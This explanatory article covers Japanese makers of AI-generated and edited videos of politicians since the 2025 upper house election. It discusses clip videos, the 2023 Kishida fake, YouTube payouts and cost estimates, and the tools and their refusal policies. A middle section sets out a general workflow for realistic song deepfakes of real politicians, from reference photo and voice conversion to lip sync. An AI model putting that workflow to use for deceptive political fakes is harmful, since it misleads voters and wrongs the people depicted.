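# Japanese creators of AI-made videos of politicians since the 2025 upper house election

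## What was Japanese online politics like when these videos appeared in July 2025?

Since the summer of 2025, people in Japan, including Hiroto Aoyama, have used generative AI to make videos of the country's politicians and posted them on YouTube and other platforms. Some of the videos are plainly comic, and some are realistic enough to mislead. The Business & Human Rights Centre's *Japan* (2026), a summary of a Japan Times report from the following winter, attributes the flood of fabricated political material to generative AI, which makes realistic video easy to produce, and to platforms such as YouTube and TikTok, which reward accounts that draw many views. Only the AI was new in 2025. Political videos already had an audience and made money, and there was already a busy trade in re-edited footage of politicians.

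Generative AI is software that learns patterns from very large collections of existing material and produces new text, pictures, sound or video from a user's instructions. An AI-made video is one whose pictures, voices or music come wholly or largely from such software. "Deepfake" is a narrower term for an AI-made or AI-altered recording that realistically shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. An AI-made cartoon of a prime minister riding a dragon would not be a deepfake, because it isn't realistic.

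Doctored footage is a real recording that someone has altered with AI or ordinary editing software. A clip video (*kirinuki*, "cutting out") is a short video that a third party cuts from longer political footage and reposts. It may be accurate, or it may mislead through what the editor leaves out, even without AI. Parody imitates something to amuse or comment, and it works only if the audience knows it is an imitation. Deception makes viewers believe that an event or statement occurred when it did not.

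### The election of 20 July 2025

Japan's parliament, the Diet, has two chambers. If they disagree on who should be prime minister, the choice of the lower house, the House of Representatives, prevails. The prime minister can dissolve the lower house and call an early election. Members of the upper house, the House of Councillors, serve fixed six-year terms, and half of its seats are up for election every three years. In an upper house election, each voter casts two ballots, one for a candidate in a local constituency and one in a nationwide proportional contest.

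The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955, went into the July 2025 election under Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, in coalition with the smaller party Komeito. According to the political scientist Hiroshi Murakami (2025), in *2025年参議院選挙における政党の政治宣伝* ("Party propaganda in the 2025 upper house election"), the LDP's proportional vote fell from 18.26 million in 2022 to 12.81 million, and its share from 34.4 to 21.6 percent. The LDP remained the largest party, but the coalition lost its majority in the upper house, and rivals within the LDP forced Ishiba out in September.

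The Constitutional Democratic Party, the main opposition, gained little from this. Its share of the proportional vote was 12.5 percent, about the same as three years earlier. Two smaller parties overtook it. The Democratic Party for the People, which campaigned on raising take-home pay, went from 6.0 percent in 2022 to 12.9 percent. Sanseito, which campaigned under the slogan "Japanese First", went from 3.3 to 12.6 percent. By Murakami's estimate, the two parties' gains roughly match the LDP's losses, most likely because voters who had given up on the LDP moved to neighbouring parties on the right and in the centre.

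Sanseito's result surprised people most. *The Far Right in Japanese Politics* (Schäfer 2025) describes it as a far-right party that went from one upper house seat to winning 14, on a platform against "globalist" elites, foreigners and a corrupt establishment. The party has its roots on YouTube. Its leader, Sohei Kamiya, started a channel in 2013 that had 338,000 subscribers and more than 3,000 videos by June 2023. In 2019 Kamiya and two collaborators, one of them a conservative YouTuber, set up another channel called "Political Party DIY", and Sanseito grew out of that channel in April 2020. Schäfer argues that politicians of this kind are native to the platforms because they built their following there before they had a party.

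Turnout also rose, from about 52 percent in 2022 to about 58.5 percent. Murakami hypothesizes that online campaigning may have brought in people who used to abstain, and cites a television report in which 13 of 15 supporters at a Sanseito rally said they had previously taken no interest in politics. Such a small sample from one party's rally is weak evidence about the national electorate.

### YouTube as a source of political news

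Japan has allowed campaigning on the internet since 2013, but online video did not look decisive until 2024. In that year's election for governor of Tokyo, Shinji Ishimaru combined rallies with many YouTube videos. Later that year Motohiko Saito, the governor of Hyogo prefecture, narrowly won re-election after the prefectural assembly had passed a no-confidence motion against him. During that race Murakami searched YouTube for "Hyogo governor election" and recorded the first 30 results. Saito and his supporters had posted more than half of them, and the opposing candidate's side had posted none.

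In a national exit poll in July 2025, the news agency Jiji Press asked voters whether they had consulted social media or video sites in deciding how to vote. In response, 46.9 percent said they had, at least to some extent, and 50.0 percent said they had not or had hardly done so. The two groups' proportional votes, which Murakami reproduces, differed sharply.

| Party | Voters who consulted social media or video sites (%) | Voters who did not (%) |
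|---|---|---|
| Sanseito | 23.9 | 7.5 |
| Democratic Party for the People | 16.5 | 9.7 |
| Liberal Democratic Party | 11.5 | 28.5 |
| Reiwa Shinsengumi (left-wing) | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Constitutional Democratic Party | 7.0 | 17.4 |
| Japan Innovation Party (conservative) | 5.9 | 8.1 |

Sanseito came first among voters who had consulted social media or video sites, but well down among those who hadn't. Based on these results and the sizes of the two groups, about three quarters of Sanseito voters in the poll had consulted such sites, compared with little more than a quarter of LDP voters.

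Murakami concludes that if most voters had relied on other media, the LDP and the Constitutional Democratic Party would have kept their lead over the newcomers. That is somewhat more than an exit poll can show. As Murakami concedes in a note, people who do not rely on social media are probably older, and older voters favoured the established parties anyway. People already drawn to Sanseito also had good reason to watch its videos, so the videos may not have caused their support. But the timing does support Murakami. Media polls had Sanseito at around 5 percent a month before the vote, so something during the campaign won it many supporters quickly. The new slogan and the videos appeared at the same time, and nobody has separated their effects.

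The parties had unequal reach on YouTube. Press counts that Murakami cites put Sanseito and the Democratic Party for the People far ahead of the rest in subscribers and followers, with totals at least one digit longer. Sanseito's main promotional video had about 20 million views by August 2025. Murakami searched YouTube for "upper house election" on polling day and the day before, and found these two parties over-represented again in roughly the first 50 results. Videos from the LDP, the Constitutional Democrats and the Communists also appeared, and many of the other results came from television stations. The search reflects one person's viewing on one account, and Murakami openly dislikes Sanseito, so it is better taken as an illustration than as a measurement.

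Presentation explains some of the gap. The LDP and the Constitutional Democrats posted long videos with titles such as "press conference". Videos sympathetic to Sanseito or Ishimaru had titles like "Total demolition in debate" and "Big counterattack on a rude reporter", and got more views. YouTube's recommendations then widen any lead. Murakami notes that watching a single political video brings up many similar ones for some time, and that videos with many views reportedly get priority, though YouTube does not publish the details of its ranking.

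### The clip-video trade

Many of these videos came from people with no formal connection to a party. A clip maker takes the liveliest part of a long recording, such as a street speech or a press conference, adds a caption and a provocative title, and posts it on a personal channel. The Japan Times reported during the July 2025 campaign that such clips, which it calls highlight videos, were playing a major role in the election. Some of their makers wanted to help a party or candidate, and others wanted advertising revenue. The paper's example is a former company employee in Tokyo, a man in his thirties, who began posting clips on YouTube in December 2023.

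Outsiders can't easily tell whether a clip maker wants money or is a committed supporter of a party, because both motives lead to much the same behaviour. YouTube shares advertising income with channels that meet its conditions. Murakami observes that a clip maker who cares only about money therefore does best by choosing whichever party is attracting attention and giving the clip an inflammatory headline.

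Parties benefit when supporters make clips from their videos. A party can post long, dull videos, tell supporters they are free to make clips from them, and let many editors find out by trial which short excerpts people will watch. If a clip maker exaggerates or lies, the politician in the clip seldom has to answer for it. Murakami reports that some observers think clips of Sanseito drew far more views than the party's own uploads, but gives no view counts.

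Clips remained popular after AI video became common. Financial News (2026) reports an Asahi Shimbun analysis of YouTube during the February 2026 campaign, which found that the most-viewed video of Sanae Takaichi, by then prime minister, was a short clip from a handshake event. A supporter pulls hard on her hand, and she lifts the taped hand and says with a smile that she is fine. The clip had more than 5.8 million views when counted. Makers of AI videos of politicians thus entered a market with a proven format and an audience used to watching political videos on strangers' channels.

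### False and edited videos in the campaign

Misleading videos also circulated in July 2025, though the documented cases relied less on AI than one might expect. *2025 POLLS* (2025), a Jiji Press report that the Thai newspaper The Nation carried four days before the vote, describes the clearest case, a widely shared post with a video about Ishiba. The post claimed that he had threatened a newscaster during a commercial break in a Nippon Television programme on 1 July, warning the newscaster not to mess with him. Viewers of the broadcast could not refute this from memory, because the scene supposedly happened off air. The Japan Fact-check Center, a nonprofit that checks online claims, rated the post false and found that the video came from edited footage. Jiji Press does not mention AI in connection with the clip, so it counts as doctored footage rather than a deepfake.

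A second case in the same report does involve AI. An upper house member of the Constitutional Democratic Party who was running for re-election complained on social media about a YouTube video in which an AI-generated voice resembling the candidate's own said things the candidate had never said. By that description, the video was an audio deepfake. But the account comes only from the candidate, and the report includes no independent check of the video.

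There were also allegations of foreign involvement. The OECD's *AI-Driven Foreign Election Interference Prompts Japanese Government Response* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, records reports that foreign actors had used generative AI and bot farms (large sets of automated accounts) to spread misinformation during the campaign, but notes that the underlying article identifies no specific incident that AI caused. Ichihara's *Japan's Upper House Election Reveals how Russian Influence Operations Infecting AI* reports that on 15 July a researcher, Ichiro Yamamoto, named five accounts on X as Russian bots spreading disinformation, and that the accounts were frozen the next day.

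Ichihara also examined the 533 comments and quote posts responding to one of Ichihara's own posts about Russian influence operations, and attributed 218 hostile ones to 94 "Russia-aligned" accounts. An account counted as aligned if several known troll or bot accounts followed it, which is a loose test because people do not choose who follows them. All of this activity consisted of posts and replies, so none of it is evidence of AI-made video.

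The parties had few ways to respond to this. The Democratic Party for the People began using AI to find false posts about itself and published corrections on its website, and Komeito introduced an AI-based fact-checking service. The internal affairs minister asked social media companies to act. An LDP official told Jiji Press that monitoring every platform was "an overwhelming task". The ruling and opposition parties had started talks on stricter rules after false information spread during the Hyogo election, and in February 2025 the LDP proposed a legal revision to clarify what social media companies must do. Concerns about freedom of expression and political activity stalled the talks, and the Diet session ended in June without passing any new rules, so the old ones still applied in the July campaign.

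### Timeline

- **3 July 2025:** The official upper house campaign begins.
- **20 July 2025:** Japan votes. Sanseito and the Democratic Party for the People make large gains.
- **23 January 2026:** Takaichi, Ishiba's successor as prime minister and LDP leader, dissolves the lower house.
- **27 January 2026:** The lower house campaign begins. A video message from Takaichi that the LDP had posted the day before passes 100 million views by 4 February, according to Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026).
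- **8 February 2026:** Japan votes for the lower house. In the final week The Star's *Japan election* (2026) reports more than 1.6 million views for an AI-altered campaign broadcast in which two opposition leaders dance together.
- **23 June 2026:** Ruling and opposition parties agree on a bill to tighten the election law's rules on fake videos, according to J-CAST News's *選挙での中傷動画根絶は出来るか、国会で与野党が法案成立で合意* (2026).
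- **13 July 2026:** The Diet enacts the new election rules. AI-generated images and videos in election campaigns will need a clear label from March 2027, according to Berita Harian's *Jepun wajibkan kandungan AI dalam kempen pilihan raya dilabel mulai Mac* (2026).

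## Who makes the videos, and why?

Hiroto Aoyama began posting AI-made videos of politicians on YouTube in July 2025, after the online excitement over the upper house election. Very little else about Aoyama is on record. There is no reliable information on how many people have watched the videos, whether they earn money or which political side, if any, Aoyama supports. The start date is weak evidence of motive, because someone who starts during a widely discussed election may be joining in the fun, taking a side or following the audience.

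Other makers have left more evidence. A few have explained themselves to newspapers, and some anonymous channels have a known format and audience.

### Trump, Putin and the peace song

One AI-made video shows US President Donald Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin singing about peace. No firm evidence connects it to Aoyama, so its maker is unknown.

When Trump pushed for a settlement of the war in Ukraine in August 2025, people in many countries made AI pictures and videos of the leaders involved. The Moscow Times' *‘AI Slop’ Turns Trump’s Ukraine Peace Drive Into Meme Fodder* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes a clip of Trump and Putin dancing with a polar bear and a fake photo of European leaders waiting glumly outside the Oval Office. ("Slop" is the usual insult for AI material mass-produced with little care.) AFP calls such content "false or satirical". Both words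 are useful here because nobody would mistake the dancing clip for news, but the fake photo could pass for a real press photo.

AI videos of singing politicians are older still. *AI videos of US leaders singing Chinese go viral in China*, from USAGM, the US government's international broadcasting agency, covers deepfakes in which American leaders perform Chinese pop songs. In one, Trump sings a duet with Kamala Harris, though neither knows Mandarin. Some of the videos also spread to Instagram, TikTok and X. Heads of government don't normally sing duets, so most viewers can see the joke even when the faces and voices are convincing. A song also needs little translation, which probably helps a maker in Japan reach viewers elsewhere.

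### The "little joke" about Kishida

The best-documented Japanese maker was active two years before Aoyama started. In November 2023, his fake video of Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, went viral. It appeared to show Kishida making explicit sexual admissions on live television, with the broadcaster Nippon Television's logo in one corner and a "Breaking News" ticker. According to The Japan Times (2023), the maker, a man in his twenties, told the press that the video had taken about an hour to make, that he meant it as a "little joke" and that he didn't think it "would create such a stir".

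The man, a 25-year-old living in Osaka, told the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper that he "made it for fun", according to *Japanese Prime Minister Kishida Also Targeted by AI Deepfake... Spreading on SNS*, a report in South Korea's The Asia Business Daily. He had trained the software on Kishida's voice, using public recordings of press conferences and party speeches. That summer he posted the original, which ran for 3 minutes and 43 seconds, on sites including Niconico, a Japanese video platform. It caused no national controversy there. A 30-second version then went up on X on 2 November and drew more than 2.32 million views within a day. The Asia Business Daily's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Kishida, Japanese PM, Spreading... "We Will Respond" (Comprehensive)* reports that he had also posted fakes of the former prime minister Shinzo Abe, and that the broadcaster objected to the Kishida video.

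There is no strong reason to doubt that he did it for amusement. He had been making such videos for a while on a site where they attracted little outside attention, and no report suggests that he made money from them. But his account covers only his intentions. People who saw 30 seconds on X had less context than those who watched nearly four minutes on Niconico, and the television graphics made the clip look more like a real broadcast.

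### What "anyone can do it" means

People often say that anyone can now make a fake, but they mean different things by it. The Yomiuri used the idea as a warning in an editorial of 6 February 2026, reproduced in QOSHE's *Social Media and Disinformation* (2026). The editorial said many people thought disinformation was getting worse because generative AI made it easier for anyone to create fake videos, and it urged voters to check reliable sources before voting.

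When makers say a video was quick to produce, it tends to work as a defence. The man behind the Kishida video said that it took him an hour and that it was a joke. The short production time is fair evidence of his intentions, since something made so quickly can hardly have been a plot. But it says little about the video's effects, because two million people can watch a video however long it took to make.

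The claim could also be a boast, though the documented Japanese makers sound surprised or a little uneasy rather than boastful. Aoyama's position is not documented well enough to assign to any of these readings. Whether the claim is true depends on the tools.

The Business & Human Rights Centre refers to the chance for anyone to earn quick money. This is a much stronger claim than that anyone can make a video, because platforms set conditions for payment and most videos get few viewers.

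### Grandmothers, anime and attack videos

Some makers avoid using politicians' faces. During the campaign for the lower house election of February 2026, a YouTube channel of AI-made grandmothers ranting about politics drew nearly six million views, according to The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation*, which relays a Japan Times report. The grandmothers do not depict real people, so they are not deepfakes. The format makes political comment funny and lets an angry old woman be ruder about a government than a newsreader can be.

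The maker's motive is less clear. As with clip makers, either a believer or someone chasing views could run the same channel. Six million views show that the format worked, but they don't reveal the maker's motive.

Craft is easier to recognise. Before the same election, a video by the YouTube channel にっこりまっこり (Nikkori Makkori) went viral. Its maker had edited it to follow the latest opening sequence of the popular anime *Jujutsu Kaisen* (Global Voices, *Why Japan’s upcoming lower house election feels like a race*, 2026). Global Voices doesn't mention AI, so the video may have been made entirely with ordinary editing software, but it is still a useful comparison. Matching politicians to a well-known title sequence shot by shot takes patience and a good knowledge of the original, and much of the pleasure for fans is in seeing how close the match is. AI tools reduce the labour in this kind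 of work, which may lead fans to admire it somewhat less.

American makers have a similar mix of motives. News Arena India's *AI politics* (2025) lists AI videos of Zohran Mamdani, the New York politician, as a creepy trick-or-treater and of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, body-slamming Trump. It notes that many such videos are clearly fake, and puts memes and money ahead of manipulation as motives. However, it also notes that politicians themselves post AI videos of their opponents, which is campaigning even when the videos are silly.

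Japan also has openly partisan video makers. The regional newspaper Shimotsuke Shimbun (2026) reports that the head of an IT company said he had used his own generative AI software to mass-produce videos against Sanae Takaichi's rivals in the 2025 LDP leadership race. News On Japan's *Controversy Erupts Over Prime Minister Takaichi’s Alleged Smear Video* reports that Takaichi has denied that she or her secretaries had any prior relationship with the man accused of making smear videos.

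### Editors for hire

The clearest Japanese evidence of a money motive comes from a related business, making videos that attack China and Chinese people. The Asia Business Daily's *'Efficient Money-Making' Among Strangers... AI-Driven Anti-Chinese Content Spreads in Japan* gives the account of a man who was paid to edit such videos at home, following a manual. He typed in phrases such as "Chinese person loudly protesting", and the software produced a convincing image within minutes. He felt uneasy at first but told himself that viewers would obviously see the videos as fiction. About half a year into the job, he began to wonder who was watching. He searched a video platform for the titles of his scripts and found many of his videos there.

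Under this arrangement, the editor earned a fee and had little idea of the audience, while whoever ran the channels stood to collect any advertising income. An editor in this position can honestly say that they made the videos for piecework pay, but that doesn't explain the client's aims. The editor's excuse is also close to that of the man who made the fake Kishida video. Both assumed, without checking, that strangers would recognise their work as fiction.

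CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, cites an Asahi Shimbun investigation in which makers of anti-China videos admitted that they had fabricated everything. It gives two examples from March 2025, when two YouTube channels posted videos accusing Chinese tourists of damaging cherry trees, so people were making such videos before the July election. CGTN calls the videos AI-generated but describes their footage as a collage of clips from several sources, which suggests that the makers used AI for only part of the work. A companion report (CGTN 2026) quotes a commentator who says that anger and resentment hold attention easily, and that hatred of a particular nation does so especially well, which brings in more views and advertising revenue.

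CGTN has an obvious interest in showing Japanese hostility to China as manufactured, and its second report also blames Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan. But the admissions come from a Japanese newspaper, and they fit the home editor's account. This evidence shows that the workforce, manuals and channels were available in Japan to anyone who wanted to make videos about politicians instead, though it doesn't show that the people who make such videos work in the same way.

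### How views become money

YouTube shares its advertising income only with channels in its partner programme. Under the terms in force in 2025, the process ran as follows.

1. A channel qualifies for advertising income once it has 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of public viewing in the past year or 10 million views of Shorts (YouTube's short vertical videos) in the past 90 days.
2. The owner applies, and YouTube reviews the channel against its rules on content.
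3. Advertisers bid for places before, during and beside the videos. The price depends on the viewer, the season and the subject, and many views carry no advertisement at all.
4. On ordinary videos the channel keeps 55 percent of the advertising revenue. Revenue from Shorts goes into a common pool, which YouTube divides by views after allowing for music costs, and the channel keeps 45 percent of its allotted share.
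5. YouTube pays monthly, once the balance has passed a minimum.

YouTube can run advertisements on videos from channels outside the programme, but it keeps all the income. An advertisement on a political video therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its maker is earning money from it.

TikTok's main scheme, the Creator Rewards Program, pays according to "qualified" views of original videos longer than one minute, so a clip as short as the 30-second Kishida fake would earn nothing. In 2025 the program also required 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the previous 30 days.

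On 15 July 2025, five days before the upper house vote, YouTube reworded its rule against paying for repetitive material and renamed the category "inauthentic content". The rule excludes videos that a channel mass-produces or builds from a template with little variation. Channels that use AI can still be paid if, for example, the maker writes a new sketch for each video, but a maker who runs a hundred headlines through the same script and synthetic narrator should not be. A separate rule on reused content covers reposting others' footage without adding much, which is a risk for makers of clip videos. Both rules govern only payment, so a channel that loses its income under them can stay online.

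What would a million views bring in? For an ordinary video the sum is:

income = (views ÷ 1,000) × share of views with advertisements × advertisers' price per thousand such views × 0.55

YouTube does not publish a standard price, so the inputs below are illustrative assumptions. The Shorts pool is assumed to allot ¥20 per thousand views. On TikTok, 60 percent of views are assumed to qualify, at ¥50 per thousand.

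| A million views of | Assumptions | Maker's income |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary YouTube video, weak advertising | 30% of views with advertisements, ¥300 per thousand | ¥49,500 |
| An ordinary YouTube video, middling | 50%, ¥600 per thousand | ¥165,000 |
| An ordinary YouTube video, strong | 70%, ¥1,000 per thousand | ¥385,000 |
| A YouTube Short | ¥20 per thousand, 45% to the channel | ¥9,000 |
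| A TikTok video over one minute | 60% of views qualify, ¥50 per thousand | ¥30,000 |

The estimated earnings depend most on the video format. Under the middle assumptions, the grandmothers' six million views would earn about ¥990,000 as ordinary videos and about ¥54,000 as Shorts. Both figures also assume that the channel was in the partner programme, which no report confirms.

A million views is also far from typical. According to an Asahi Shimbun count reported in The Asia Business Daily's *YouTube Reshapes Japan's Election*, people posted about 90,000 election-related videos on YouTube during the 2026 lower house campaign. The videos, which include those made without AI, drew about 2.8 billion views, roughly ten times as many as in the 2024 election. They averaged about 31,000 views each, which would earn about ¥5,100 on the middling assumptions. A few hits must have drawn a large share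 of the views, so most makers would have earned less than that.

Whether such sums are worthwhile depends on how long a video takes to make. Rakko Keyword's *youtube収益の目安はいくら？* (2026) ("What can you expect to earn from YouTube?"), a guide from a Japanese marketing-tool company, opens with someone considering YouTube as a side job, who worries about how much a video will earn when it takes hours to make. Five thousand yen is poor pay for two days of editing but decent pay for an hour. AI shortens the work, which makes videos for small audiences worth making and rewards people who post a lot. YouTube's rule on mass production is meant to deny payment for such posting, so the business depends on how well YouTube enforces the rule.

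### The same trade abroad

Investigators in other countries have measured the business on a larger scale. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, traced 26 heavily automated channels that had been active since the summer of 2025. They averaged about 75 million views each, more than ten times the grandmothers' total, although one channel had only 13 subscribers. The scripts, pictures, narration and thumbnails all showed signs of AI, and the video descriptions on at least one channel still contained a chatbot's framing text. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) found partisan channels that had reached millions before YouTube suspended most of them. Stan (2026), in *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with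 blue-state doom*, found YouTube struggling a year later with channels that invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-run American states. The German broadcaster DW found a TikTok video with more than 360,000 views in which an AI voice announced a fictitious German petrol price of €3 a litre. Some operators use human presenters instead. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, describes a middle-aged actor called "William" who reads AI-written scripts about American politics at a kitchen table and whose videos have had more than 14 million views.

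## How is such a video made, and can anyone now do it?

A song video of two politicians, like the one of Trump and Putin singing about peace, requires a picture of each person, software to animate the pictures, voices, a song, lip movements that match it, and some editing. In 2023, a maker usually needed a separate program for each job. As of late 2026, a single service can do most of them. There is no record of the tools used to make the Trump and Putin video, but the general method is well known.

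### From one photograph to moving pictures

The creator starts with a reference picture, which can be a photograph or a still from an AI image generator that already shows the two politicians side by side. A video model then computes how the scene might move. The model is a neural network, software with a vast number of adjustable values that engineers tune using examples, in this case videos with written descriptions.

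Given a photograph and a text description, the software selects at random from the many videos that could plausibly fit the description and open with a frame roughly matching the photograph, according to *Video Generation Models*, a survey of the field by Li, Gu and colleagues (2026). A second run gives a different result, so makers often generate the same shot several times.

Most leading models do this by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it bit by bit:

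1. An encoder compresses the reference picture into a much smaller grid of numbers.
2. The software fills a similar grid, large enough for the whole clip, with random noise.
3. The network estimates which part of the grid is noise, and the software subtracts some of it. This repeats many times, and the text and the picture steer every estimate.
4. A decoder expands the cleaned grid into ordinary frames.

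The network learns to recognise noise by training on real videos. *Latent Space Jam* (2026), a paper on controlling the layout of AI video, describes how engineers add noise to a clean example in stages and train the network to predict that noise at each stage. The usual formula is noisy = √a × clean + √(1 − a) × noise, where a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A network that can predict the noise at every value of a can also start from pure noise and work backwards. Many recent models use flow matching, a closely related method in which the network predicts the direction from noise to picture.

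Compression keeps generating a video manageable. Ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second and 1,280 by 720 pixels comes to about 660 million numbers. Open models such as Wan 2.1 and HunyuanVideo shrink height and width eightfold and time fourfold, and keep 16 numbers for each remaining position, which leaves about 14 million numbers in total.

Frames stay consistent because the network cleans up all of them together. It divides the compressed video into small patches, each covering part of the picture for a short time, and compares every patch with every other in a calculation called attention. A patch showing Putin's left eye in the first second therefore affects the patch showing it six seconds later, even if his head has turned and moved across the screen. Many earlier models handled time in a separate step, which makes a moving face harder to follow. *VideoCanvas* (2025), a paper on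 filling in missing parts of videos, reports that this separate design gave poorer results than attention across space and time at once. The drawback of comparing all the patches is the amount of computing required. Twice as many patches means four times as many comparisons, which is one reason clips are short.

A single photograph can be enough because the training videos already contain many examples of how heads turn, jackets crease and light moves across a cheek. The photograph only has to supply the particular face. *Versatile Transition Generation with Image-to-Video Diffusion* (2025) describes a system that uses the picture in two ways. The software translates the picture into the same kind of code as the text, which conveys roughly what the picture shows. It also attaches the picture to the starting noise of every frame, which preserves finer detail.

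The network invents whatever the photograph doesn't show. A front view shows little of a politician's profile or teeth, so the result may look fine to a stranger but wrong to someone who often sees that politician on the news. Videos of very famous people can be more accurate because the training data may include many other pictures of them.

Errors also build up as a video gets longer. Li and colleagues list "identity drift" as a common failure, in which the person at the end of a long video no longer quite matches the person at the start. Extra reference pictures help, as does cutting to a new shot early, which music videos already do.

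A maker can also start from real footage. In this method, which the survey calls video-to-video, the software changes what is in the picture but keeps the original layout and movement. The altered campaign broadcast in which two party leaders dance probably needed more than this method, since the original would not have contained the dance. Its maker may have animated a still image or borrowed the movement from another video.

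### The voice, the song and the lips

Voice-cloning software separates the sound of a person's voice from the words spoken and applies that sound to new words. Politicians are easy subjects because hours of clear recordings of them are public. The man behind the 2023 Kishida video trained his software on such recordings. Newer tools need much less. 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* (2026), a Chinese report on falling video prices, says that Vidu Q4 Preview, released on 8 October 2026, accepts up to 15 reference pictures and three reference recordings.

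Politicians' speeches contain no singing, so a common approach is to start with a finished song and convert the vocal. Software replaces the singer's timbre with the politician's and keeps the words, melody and timing the same. The song can come from a music generator. By October 2025, according to The Star's *YouTube users trip over fake AI tributes to Charlie Kirk* (2025), AI tools could create songs from simple text prompts and mimic the voices of famous artists. If viewers recognise the faces, a parody often needs only a rough likeness of the voice.

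To synchronise the lips, the software matches each short unit of sound to a mouth shape. Lips have to close for "m", "b" and "p", and viewers soon notice when they don't. Older tools typically redrew the mouth in an existing clip, while newer models can generate the picture and sound together. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* announced synchronised dialogue and sound effects on 30 September 2025, and the *Sora 2 System Card* lists synchronised audio among the capabilities that earlier video models had struggled to achieve.

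Editing comes last. Even with 30-second clips, a two-minute song needs four, and usually more because some will be unusable. The maker lays the good ones over the song and adds captions, for which ordinary editing software is still the safer choice. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* (2026), a Chinese test of four leading video tools, reports that Chinese characters on shop signs still come out as gibberish. Japanese uses many of the same characters, so Japanese makers probably have the same trouble.

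### Time, cost and skill since 2023

The hour that the Kishida video took is weak evidence that making a fake was already easy in 2023, because its maker had practice and the hour may not have included training the voice. The tools have changed a good deal since then.

| | Late 2023 | July 2025 | October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a typical clip | A few seconds | 5 to 10 seconds | 15 to 30 seconds |
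| Sound | Separate tools | Separate in most tools | Usually built in |
| Imitating a voice | Often meant training on many recordings | A short sample could be enough | Some video tools take a sample directly |
| Putting it together | By hand | Mostly by hand | By hand or by an AI agent |

In July 2025 most AI video models still made silent clips. The main exception was Google's Veo 3, which had been making eight-second clips with speech and music since May, so Japanese creators who started that summer began just as AI video was gaining sound. The figures for late 2026 come from *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026), which summarises a ranking based on blind comparisons by human viewers.

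The price per second is now very low. Vidu's cheapest launch price was 0.09 yuan, so two minutes of video would cost 10.8 yuan, or about ¥240 at ¥22 to the yuan. The real bill depends on how many attempts fail:

cost = seconds of finished video × price per second × attempts per usable clip

If each usable clip takes five attempts, the same video costs about ¥1,200. That is well below the roughly ¥5,100 that an average election video earns by the earlier estimate, but the same number of views on a Short would earn only about ¥280. A maker who pays for five attempts per clip would therefore lose money on the average Short, even at the cheapest price.

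Failed attempts are common. The DoNews testers spent 100 yuan on just a few videos. They describe a lead character who changes into someone else between shots, and noodles that spin unconvincingly around chopsticks. In July 2026, *AI视频*, DoNews' running list of AI video news, carried a headline about some tools getting more expensive while others slashed prices.

Professional work costs far more. *融资密集落地 AI视频大模型竞速商业化* (2026), a 新华网 report on investment in AI video, cites an executive in the business who said AI had cut the cost of making a short drama from 300,000–500,000 yuan to 30,000–50,000 yuan. Executives have reason to advertise such savings, but even the reduced cost is several hundred thousand yen or more, so the work still takes a lot of labour, computing or both.

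The skill required has changed most. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) describes an experiment in which the creator Nate Herk gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one open-ended instruction to make a YouTube video about its own release. The system researched the subject, wrote a script, narrated it in a cloned voice, added a digital presenter, and edited the result with music and sound effects. In a second example, someone used Claude Opus 5.5 to make a promotional video for a start-up for two dollars. That model writes code that draws animations, so the example shows that a video can be assembled cheaply more than it shows that realistic footage is cheap. Neither video faked a politician, but scripting and editing were the parts of the job that still took some practice in 2025.

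So the makers' claim is broadly right if it means that an adult with a phone or computer and a little money can produce a clip. Kling, the video tool of the Chinese company Kuaishou, passed 100 million users in early June 2026, up from 60 million at the end of 2025, according to company figures in the 新华网 report. A user base that large must include people who are not film editors.

### What the tools refuse

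A video service can refuse a request because of a name in the text, a face in the uploaded picture or something in the finished frames. Companies also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. A rule against using people's likenesses without permission blocks any realistic video of a real person who hasn't agreed to it, including the Trump and Putin duet and a fabricated confession. A rule against deception permits the duet, but a person or an automated system then has to judge whether viewers will understand that it's a joke.

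OpenAI restricted the use of people's likenesses in Sora 2. At launch, it blocked videos of living public figures unless they had authorized the use of their face and voice through a dedicated feature. It initially allowed videos of dead public figures, but in October 2025 it stopped those of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained. Google's general policy on generative AI, as revised in December 2024, instead banned impersonation intended to deceive and allowed for artistic exceptions. Individual Google products can have stricter filters.

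Seedance 2.0, a model from TikTok's developer ByteDance, could produce convincing videos of real people. The agent of the Hong Kong comedian Stephen Chow objected to AI copies of Chow that were spreading online. Under pressure, ByteDance had suspended the function by 11 February 2026, three days after Japan's lower house election, according to DoNews. It has since released Seedance 2.5, so the suspension may no longer hold.

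Sora, which had the strictest documented rule on politicians, has been unavailable since OpenAI withdrew it on 26 April 2026. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* (2026) says OpenAI was cutting projects that used too much server capacity. The main tools in late 2026 include Kling 4.0, Seedance 2.5, Vidu Q4, Alibaba's Wan 3.0 and Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which DoNews says topped two public rankings on 5 November. There is no reliable comparison of how these tools, or those of rivals such as xAI and Runway, handle Japanese politicians' faces.

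Company rules also matter less than they did when every good model was a closed service. gen-ai.news reports that at least one of the top three models by quality now has open weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run such a model, and decide which requests it should block.

### 43,000 suspected fakes in two months

The best Japanese figure for the scale of AI imitation comes from entertainment. The Japan Publicity Rights Protection Organization, a nonprofit that defends performers' rights over their names and images, looked for AI-made posts from about two months starting in June 2025. It counted faces and voices that closely resembled those of Japanese celebrities and voice actors and that it suspected were used without consent. Japan Today's *43,000 non-consensual AI celebrity deepfakes created in 2 months* (2026), a report by the Kyodo news agency, gives the breakdown.

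| Suspected posts | Number |
|---|---|
| Using a likeness | 43,138 |
| Using a voice | 345 |
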